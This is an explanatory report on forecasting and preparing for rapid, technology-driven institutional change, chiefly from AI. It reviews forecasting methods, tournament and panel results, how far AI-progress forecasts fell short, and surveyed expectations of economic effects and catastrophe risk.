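# Forecasting and Preparing for Fast, Severe Institutional Change Caused by Technology

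## What is fast, severe institutional change, and what does it mean to prepare for it?

An institution is an organisation or a settled set of rules by which a society does something, such as a court, a central bank, a school system or a labour market. Institutions change all the time, partly because of new technology, and they usually keep up. Sometimes, though, a technology changes the conditions an institution works under so quickly that serious harm occurs before the people who run it can adjust. A fast, severe scenario is a possible future in which this happens. Most of the present worry is about artificial intelligence (AI), but earlier technologies, a pandemic and a sudden opening of trade have posed the same problem.

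Whether a change is fast depends on the institution's response time, which is the time its people need to notice a problem, decide what to do, carry out the decision and see it take effect. A bank regulator can inspect a bank, order it to raise money and close it within months, so a threat that takes five years to develop leaves plenty of time. Five years is very fast for a pension system, because it makes promises to thirty-year-olds that fall due decades later, and governments usually phase in changes slowly so that people can plan around them.

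In a kitchen fire at night, a family's response time runs from when someone first smells smoke or hears the alarm until the last child is outside. The response window is the time between the first usable warning and serious harm, which here occurs when the stairs fill with smoke. Everyone gets out if the response time is shorter than the window. Preparedness means the plans, powers, stocks, skills and staff put in place beforehand to speed up the response or reduce the harm. The family can prepare by installing a smoke alarm, which lengthens the window by warning them earlier, and by keeping a key near the door, which shortens their response time.

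Severity is the size of the harm, and it has no natural unit. The Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and scores forecasts, uses two thresholds in a survey from May and June 2026. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a major harm event as anything AI-driven that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and a global catastrophe as an event that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. Thresholds like these are easy to check, but they would miss a court system with a ten-year queue, or a region whose workers never again find comparable jobs.

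### Preventing, softening and recovering

Prevention stops the event from happening, as when the family replaces the old wiring. Softening limits the damage if a fire starts, with an extinguisher or a fire door. Recovery deals with the aftermath, through insurance or a relative with a spare room. Recovery also takes work beforehand, since the family has to buy insurance before the fire.

Proposals about AI divide along the same lines. A government that blocks the release of a dangerous AI system is trying to prevent harm. Retraining support and modernised unemployment insurance soften the loss of a job and help people recover from it, but they don't stop AI from replacing workers. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a 2026 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, collected predictions from economists and others about the effects of six policies, including these two.

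Preparation takes money and attention, and some of both is spent on false alarms, meaning warnings of, or preparations for, events that do not happen. False alarms also make people stop listening to warnings. Planners can limit these problems by using a trigger, an observable event agreed in advance that sets off a planned action. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest two triggers for AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Planners should revise any assumption that advanced AI is far off once AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, or once AI automates more than half of AI research. They also draw a parallel with defence planners, who prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is.

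### Three kinds of speed

Technology improves, people adopt it, and institutions change as a result, each at a different speed. Arguments about AI often switch between these three processes. Sarma and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction, between technical capability, operational deployment and societal transformation, and argue that much of the apparent disagreement about AI's timing arises because people are forecasting different things.

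Driverless cars show how far a technology's capability can run ahead of its diffusion and of institutional change. In 2025 Waymo was already selling rides in cars that needed no human intervention within their permitted areas. Yet *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such cars provided only about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from first availability into ordinary use, had barely begun, and traffic law and motor insurance still largely assumed a human driver. People who track computing often describe its improvement by a doubling time, the time a growing quantity takes to double, but nobody has a comparable figure for how fast a court changes.

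A person can expect AI to outperform most professionals by 2030 and still expect hospitals to look much the same, because procurement, liability and habit slow change. An institution may also have to change before most people use the technology. For example, a few pupils using a good essay-writing program are enough to make a teacher doubt every essay written at home.

### How to read a forecast

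A probability states how likely an event is, so one outcome seldom proves it wrong. A forecaster who gives rain a 20% chance isn't wrong just because it rains. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so about a fifth of the events they put at 20% should happen. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes a study that compared forecasts on about one million questions and contracts with how often the events occurred.

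Many questions ask for a date or a quantity instead. A forecaster's median is then the value they think the true answer is equally likely to fall above or below. The "median expert" is the person whose answer is in the middle when a group's answers are ranked. Headline figures about AI are usually the median expert's median forecast.

A median does not describe the tails, the unlikely ends of the range, which people preparing for trouble most need to know about. Murphy and colleagues typically ask for a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. The forecaster still sees a 25% chance that the result will exceed the highest of these, and the answers do not show by how much. To draw a full curve, the researchers have to assume a shape for the tails. The Forecasting Research Institute's economic study also reports 80% credible intervals, ranges that a forecaster thinks have an 80% chance of containing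 the true value, which still leaves a 20% chance that it falls outside.

A group's combined forecast can also span a wide range because everyone is unsure, or because half the group is confident of fast change and the other half is confident of slow change. Murphy and colleagues separate these two causes using the standard identity that total variance equals the average variance within each person's forecast plus the variance between people's central estimates.

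Forecasters often start with a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. If a river has flooded a town five times in a hundred years, a sensible starting estimate is a 5% chance of a flood each year. With a new technology, it is hard to decide which past events are comparable. AI might be comparable to electricity and the car, or it might have no comparable precedent.

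A conditional forecast says what would happen if some other thing were true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster gives rapid AI progress a 20% chance, and puts the chance of a labour market crisis at 30% if progress is rapid and 5% if it is not. The overall chance of a crisis is then

0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.10, or 10%.

Six of those ten percentage points come from the rapid case, which the forecaster thinks is unlikely. The 10% figure alone doesn't show this.

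However, conditional forecasts do not establish causes. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) gives the example of asking whether the American economy will be worse in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. The answer may be yes simply because a bad economy would help them win. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress may also have looser regulation or heavier investment, so a gap between forecasts for a rapid and a slow world can reflect those differences as well as the effects of AI progress itself.

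Forecasters say a question has resolved once its answer is known, and they can then score the forecasts. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, describes the Brier score as a common measure. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

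Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If the true chance is q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals q. The score is less useful for rare events, because saying 1% when the truth is 5% raises it by an average of only 0.0016 per question. Detecting that error takes a great many questions, which is difficult for catastrophes because they are rare.

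### The tournament and the panel

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. This led him to question what made them experts and to study their forecasts (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He later co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute.

A superforecaster is a person whose past forecasts in scored tournaments were among the most accurate. The institute's studies use the label for people who finished in the top 2% in some year of a forecasting tournament run by a research agency of the American intelligence services, and for people with a very accurate record on the public site Good Judgment Open. By July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity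 with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, although the human forecasts in that comparison dated from 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a more recent contest in which ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the best AI team, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

Much of the evidence on how people forecast fast change comes from two exercises by the Forecasting Research Institute. One of them, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or experts on particular threats. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The organisers wanted to see whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether accuracy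 about the near future is associated with particular beliefs about the distant future.

The tournament's 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were narrow, such as the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, or the year an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Others concerned human extinction. Only the shorter-term questions can be scored soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 had known answers by mid-2025 and that the next batch resolves in 2030.

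The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began in June 2025 and asks the same people five or six questions about once a month. Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts who completed at least one of the first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. Respondents explain their reasons, and prizes for accuracy encourage them to report what they really think. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

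Because the panel is ongoing, the organisers can repeat a question and see how opinions change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the first time they did this, after nine months, with a question about AI's effect on society by 2040.

The experts who took part were not fully representative of those invited. About 28% had ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of invitees. Staff of the leading AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents but 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring, but reweighting cannot account for the opinions of people who declined for reasons the organisers did not measure.

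### Slow, moderate and rapid progress

In its first survey, the panel received three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030. They cover what AI can do, not how widely people use it. An ability counts only if using the system costs no more than a suitable professional's 2025 salary for the same working time, and if the system is reliable, which usually means at least as reliable as people who do the task for a living.

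| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely a new and workable solution to a hard problem | Automated laboratories with human assistants make quick improvements, not revolutions | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
| Software | About half of freelance jobs that take an experienced person eight hours | Almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | No human freelancer can do better |
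| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a mainstream publisher would accept with normal editing | Novels of prize-winning quality |
| Business | Resolves most customer complaints | Runs operational projects lasting several days | Manages companies as well as highly competent chief executives |
| Driving | No car can drive itself everywhere | Cars go anywhere a human driver can | Such cars are 99.9% safer than human drivers and can leave the road |
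| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any American home at human speed | Work in any home in the world, and fix the plumbing |

In the rapid-progress scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Each scenario describes many abilities at once, so none fits if software advances quickly while robots lag. In that case, panellists are instructed to pick the scenario that is closest overall.

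The question asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was. A forecaster who was certain that a quarter of the panel would choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate" would answer 25% for rapid, while believing there was no chance that a majority would choose it. The institute at first reported the average answers as probabilities and later changed its wording.

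Rapid progress also differs from a fast, severe scenario. The descriptions don't include bank failures, mass unemployment or overwhelmed courts. The damage would also depend on how ready institutions were, so moderate progress could do more harm in an unprepared place than rapid progress would in a prepared one.

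## How well have forecasters judged the speed of technological change?

Most participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve. Three of the questions about AI progress concerned benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems that developers use to compare AI systems. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long passages. A fourth question concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

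| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same advance in language models lay behind all four results, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise than as four separate ones. If the four questions had been independent, multiplying the probabilities would put the chance of all four results at about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'.

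AI progress had surprised forecasters before. The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a forecasting experiment on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. Sarma and colleagues recount that superforecasters from the company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margins, and did so again in the second year, when machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated.

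The tournament's participants made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000, about 32 and 60 times the actual amount.

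Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did on both AI and climate, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Accuracy on these questions was also unrelated to forecasters' views of humanity's long-term risks, so the results so far do little to show whose warnings about the distant future to believe.

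### Why simple rules beat individual forecasters

Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the recent trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and others were about slow-moving quantities whose trends continued.

When an event is unlikely, the Brier score can favor the worse forecaster for years. Suppose an attack of some kind has a 2% chance of happening each year. After three quiet years, a forecaster who always says 0% has a perfect score and beats one who correctly says 2%. Over a typical century, with two attacks and 98 quiet years, the penalties add up to 2.00 for the first forecaster and 1.96 for the second.

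People add noise when they forecast slow-moving quantities. A forecaster's expected squared error is the square of their bias (how far off they are on average) plus the variance of their forecasts around that average. A mechanical rule that extends the trend doesn't add this variance, and its bias is small as long as the quantity keeps changing as before. A person who adjusts the trend on a hunch will therefore usually make the forecast worse.

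Combining many people's forecasts cancels much of the noise. Taking the median of the tournament participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, a large gain given that the groups of participants were all within 0.18 standard deviations of one another. There was weak evidence that these combined forecasts beat the no-change rule, and they did not beat trend extrapolation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) cites an earlier long-term study in which crude statistical extrapolations predicted political outcomes better than political experts did.

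A forecast of "no change" is still a poor guide to upheaval, because a planner who relied on it would never get a warning. It must have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose steeply, but it made up for this with accurate forecasts on questions where little happened.

### Faster than expected

AI progress continued to exceed most forecasts after the tournament. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions from several groups, as well as Todd's own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were usually somewhat too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

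One of the largest errors was on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers a computer can check. In August 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, forecast that the best AI score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the average forecast, but AI systems had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

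METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with 80% success, measured by how long they take a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel began its survey on 20 April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, less than three weeks into the survey, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was most of the increase that panellists expected by the end of the year.

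Forecasters made their largest error in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, thirty years away. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000. AI appears to have solved one of them, concerning the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. Formal validation could take several years. Todd reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

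Others who followed AI closely were also surprised. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert on their panel gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the advance. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

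Forecasters even misjudged AI's progress at forecasting. In 2025 Robert de Neufville, a skilled forecaster, wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) judged that they had come close. De Neufville changed position partly because the models had solved open mathematics problems, which de Neufville had thought required a kind of insight they lacked.

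Todd's exercise covers only one period, when AI improved unusually quickly. In early 2025 nobody could be sure whether a recent acceleration would last, and Todd forecast a rate between the old trend and the new one. Forecasts made this way will be too low if the acceleration lasts and too high if it fades, so a single run of underestimates does not establish a permanent bias.

### Forecasts that were right or ran ahead

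Some forecasters did expect the fast trend. AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the respondents' median forecasts for the end of that year with the results.

| Quantity | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems, 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
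| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

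While the survey was open, a new OpenAI model, o3, raised several of the starting scores, including FrontierMath's to 24%, which made the task easier for later respondents. But the group's FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was still almost exactly right, whereas Todd's forecast for the end of 2026, made eight months after the survey, was too low.

The respondents were far from typical. AI Digest recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Respondents who expected such machines to arrive later did about as well on the benchmarks, so that belief probably doesn't explain the group's success. Some of the most confident people expected too much. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that two of the project's own staff, Daniel Kokotajlo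 and Thomas Larsen, did worst on RE-Bench because they expected faster progress than occurred.

Both contributed to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of fast change in recent years. It describes in detail how AI could take over the writing of software and then become far more capable than people, all by the end of 2027. The forecasters thought 2027 the most likely single year for this, but their medians were later because they thought much slower progress was also possible. Events could therefore happen somewhat later than in the scenario and still match what they expected.

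In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the pace of progress on each measurable quantity with the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They estimated that overall progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, and in July they revised the estimate to about 75%. Scores on SWE-Bench Verified were among the furthest behind the predicted pace. The scenario had them rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but they reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.

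These grades depend a lot on the method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by averaging over categories of prediction, but averaging over individual predictions gave 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) regraded the predictions in August and put the pace at 70–90%, after dropping some older ones, including benchmark forecasts for mid-2025 that had proved too fast. Some of the apparent catching up may come from that change. The graders are also judging their own predictions, although they published them in advance and list the misses.

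By November, AI seemed to be speeding up AI progress more than the *AI 2027* scenario had predicted. METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put it five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. But the estimate covers only one company, and METR's range for the overall acceleration was 1.3 to 3 times. At the low end of that range, the gap between the scenario and reality would be small.

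Famous predictions about particular jobs have done much worse. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better at reading scans within about five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have a million driverless taxis on the road in 2020, but it had none that year.

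AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five predictions settled by September, four of them misses. The misses are the radiologist forecast and the predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and that AI agents would join the workforce. The one hit is the olympiad gold medal forecast. The site collects "the loudest public predictions about AI", so its success rate describes people who make bold claims in public, not forecasters in general.

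A larger set of forecasts had less extreme results. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, made 69 forecasts between 2018 and 2025 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. These totals are hard to interpret without knowing how likely each outcome seemed beforehand, since a forecaster can score well by making only safe predictions. They also don't show whether the wrong forecasts overestimated or underestimated the speed of change.

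### Money, jobs and public attention

Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue more consistently than almost anything else. AI Digest's respondents expected rapid progress, but their revenue forecast was still too low by nearly half. Superforecasters predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would together reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027* put the leading company's annualised revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast, $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year, may be too high.

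Most forecasters also slightly underestimated AI use at work. They expected AI to assist with about 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7%.

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to cause no large change in GDP or employment by now, and they have been right. But this is weak evidence about what comes next, because someone who thinks AI will never transform the economy and someone who thinks it will do so in 2030 would both have predicted little economic change by 2026.

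People who expected rapid progress overestimated how much public concern about AI would grow. It rose about a seventh as much as AI Digest's respondents had forecast. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists public attention as the biggest error in *AI 2027*. Its authors wonder whether the survey question they had chosen was a poor measure, because AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. In the scenario, the Chinese government also merged the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the update reports no sign of a merger.

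### The longer record

Many people discount today's forecasts because AI has disappointed before. Muehlhauser (2016) reviewed old predictions about AI to see whether past hype should make anyone more sceptical now. In 1965, for example, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can.

More recent surveys of the field have a better record. In 2016, 352 AI researchers gave dates for 32 milestones, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events seven years later, just after the release of ChatGPT, and judged them "just right" overall. But the researchers surveyed in December 2024 were wrong by decades about the date of the advance in mathematics. It is hard to find a consistent bias towards predicting change too early or too late across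 these sixty years.

The accuracy of forecasts about other technologies also varies by field. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had a panel check the list, and it judged fewer than half of the predictions good and timely. But about 80% of the predictions about computers and communications had come true.

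Computing has a long, regular trend that helps forecasters, an advantage other fields share only in part. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* gives genomics and solar energy as further examples of fields where single breakthroughs are unpredictable but progress over many years has been surprisingly smooth. In 2013 Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested this on 62 technologies by using only the data available at earlier dates to forecast later costs. Two simple formulas did well. In one, cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, and in the other it falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles.

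Official projections of solar power went wrong because they departed from such a trend. For much of the 2000s and 2010s, the main scenarios of the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, showed annual solar installations levelling off. Installations kept growing, and the next edition would start from the higher figure and show them levelling off again. The scenarios assumed existing or announced policies and were not meant as the agency's best guess, but many governments and companies read them as forecasts.

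The tournament's participants badly overestimated hydrogen and carbon capture, so forecasters do not underestimate all clean technology. Forecasters could extend decades of falling costs and rising production for solar panels, but only a handful of plants captured carbon from the air.

Trends also sometimes break. AI Impacts, a research group, searched the history of technology for abrupt jumps, and by 2020 it had found ten that each equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. One was the first nuclear weapon, which released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. Another was a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at up to about 93 degrees above absolute zero, when the previous record was below 40.

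Ten cases in all of recorded technology suggest that such jumps are rare, but they do not give a proper base rate, because the researchers looked where they or others already suspected a jump. They could have examined countless other trends. A jump in a technical measure may also have little effect on society, as with the new superconductors, which left most institutions unchanged. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, changed world politics within a few years.

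### Errors differ by quantity

Some AI forecasts have been too low on one subject and too high on another, so no single adjustment for optimism or pessimism would correct them. In the AI Digest survey, forecasts were close on most benchmarks, far too low on revenue and far too high on public concern. The same people answered every question, so differences in temperament between forecasters don't explain the pattern. *AI 2027* was similar, with revenue at or ahead of its predictions and public attention well behind.

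Overall, forecasters have underestimated AI's capabilities more than its effects on society, and they overestimated some of those effects. Revenue doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because it depends on customers as well as on the technology, yet it has grown faster than almost anyone expected. GDP, employment and politics have changed little so far, much as cautious forecasters expected.

Slow social change is only partly reassuring, because some dangers depend on capability alone. Epoch AI describes an example from the 2025 survey. OpenAI rated its models' potential to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as "medium", and respondents gave a 30% chance that the company would raise the rating to "high" within the year, which it did. Respondents had doubted that a model could meaningfully help someone with only basic training. Such help could do great harm even if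 very few people ever used it.

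## Why do forecasters give fast, severe scenarios little weight?

Forecasters may give little weight to a fast, severe scenario because they think fast change is unlikely, or because they expect its consequences to be mild even if it comes. Most people who forecast AI's effects on the economy hold both views.

The most detailed evidence comes from *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. Respondents gave a probability for each of the slow, moderate and rapid-progress scenarios. They also forecast the American economy, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming each one in turn.

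On average, economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance. Superforecasters gave it 12.6%, AI experts 16.1% and the public 18.1%. The table shows the median economist's forecasts for 2050 (for growth, the average over 2045–2049).

| | Recent figure | All things considered | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 59.2% | 55.0% |
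| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 75.0% | 73.1% | 80.0% |
| Median household income | $80,610 | $93,175 | $91,864 | $100,000 |

Labour force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. The institute subtracts the rapid forecast from the slow one and attributes about four percentage points of the fall in participation, or roughly 10 million workers, to AI. The median economist still expects unemployment of 6%. People who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed, so participation can fall steeply while unemployment hardly changes.

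The economic growth and concentration of wealth in the scenario have some precedent. American growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, and the richest tenth last held 80% of the country's wealth in 1939. But there is no precedent for machines as capable as the scenario describes.

The two discounts, a low probability of rapid progress and a small expected effect on growth, multiply. If we treat the medians as averages, economists who became certain of rapid progress but still expected 3.5% growth from it would raise their overall forecast by one point, from 2.5% to 3.5%. If they instead kept the probability at 14% but expected rapid progress to bring 10% growth, their forecast would rise by about 0.9 points, since 0.14 × (10 − 3.5) = 0.91. They would have to change both beliefs to forecast 10% growth.

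Economists disagree with one another mainly about the economic effects of AI. Differences over what would happen within a given scenario made up 16.1% of the total variance in their growth forecasts for 2030, while differences over how likely the scenarios were made up only 0.3%. Most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, that people broadly agree about the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become.

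The 0.3% results partly from the mild forecasts. A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds only one percentage point to growth, raising its probability from 6.7% to 20% changes the overall forecast by about 0.13 percentage points. Economists may also have imagined quite different AI systems when they considered "rapid progress", which would make a disagreement about AI look like one about economics.

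### Why economists expect mild effects

The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that AI would spread slowly and unevenly. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity measurably, and the economists expected similar delays with AI. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, the time it takes to build data centres, trade wars, an ageing population and falling immigration. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

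Forecasters can easily count some of these obstacles twice. The rapid scenario already assumes AI that works as cheaply and reliably as people. An economist who thinks a chip shortage will prevent such AI should give the scenario a lower probability, but shouldn't also lower the growth forecast within the scenario for the same reason. A shortage could still limit how many copies of the AI companies can run, so part of the cut to the growth forecast may be justified.

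A low growth forecast can come from someone who thinks severe effects are possible. One economist wrote that under rapid progress humanity might lose control of AI or of global stability, which could destroy most of civilisation and reduce growth to zero. Someone who considers both a boom and a collapse possible may forecast moderate growth. If progress is rapid, the median economist's 80% interval for growth in the late 2040s runs from 1% to 7%.

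The institute pooled the economists' full distributions and found roughly a one-in-seven chance that labor force participation would be below 45% in 2050 if progress is rapid. Multiplying that by the 14% chance of rapid progress gives about a 2% chance that both happen, in which case tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

The forecasts for 2030 are mild partly because of timing. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth question covers the five years ending at the start of that year. An economist could therefore expect an immediate boom once AI reached the level in the rapid scenario and still forecast ordinary growth for the period. Timing does not explain the forecasts for the late 2040s, when AI at that level would have been available for well over a decade.

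### Forecasts of harm

Forecasts of catastrophe depend much more on the pace of AI progress than forecasts of economic growth do. In its mid-2026 risk survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity. The median expert put the chance by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. The figures were 1% and 5% by 2050, and 2% and 10% by 2100. The risk by 2030 is over twelve times higher in the rapid case than in the slow one, whereas economists expect growth in the 2040s to be less than twice as high.

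Most of the near-term risk may therefore come from a scenario that forecasters consider unlikely. In February 2026 the panel's median expert gave rapid progress 20%. If moderate progress were no more dangerous than slow progress, the overall risk by 2030 would be

0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 0.08% = 0.26%,

with about three-quarters of it coming from the rapid case. Medians from separate surveys do not combine exactly, so this is only a rough figure.

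Experts and superforecasters on the panel thought serious harm from AI was more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The public's figure was 35%. If such an event occurs, the median expert sees a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance of one by that date. Respondents most often expected it to result from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

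Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about how bad things could get. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

METR and the institute ran a pilot survey that separated beliefs about the pace of AI progress from beliefs about its consequences. Only eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters took part. They estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress before 2029, measured by "effective compute", which is how many times as much computing power developers would have needed to match a newer model using an older model's methods. The acceleration would count as threefold if effective compute grew by as large a factor in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

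The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%.

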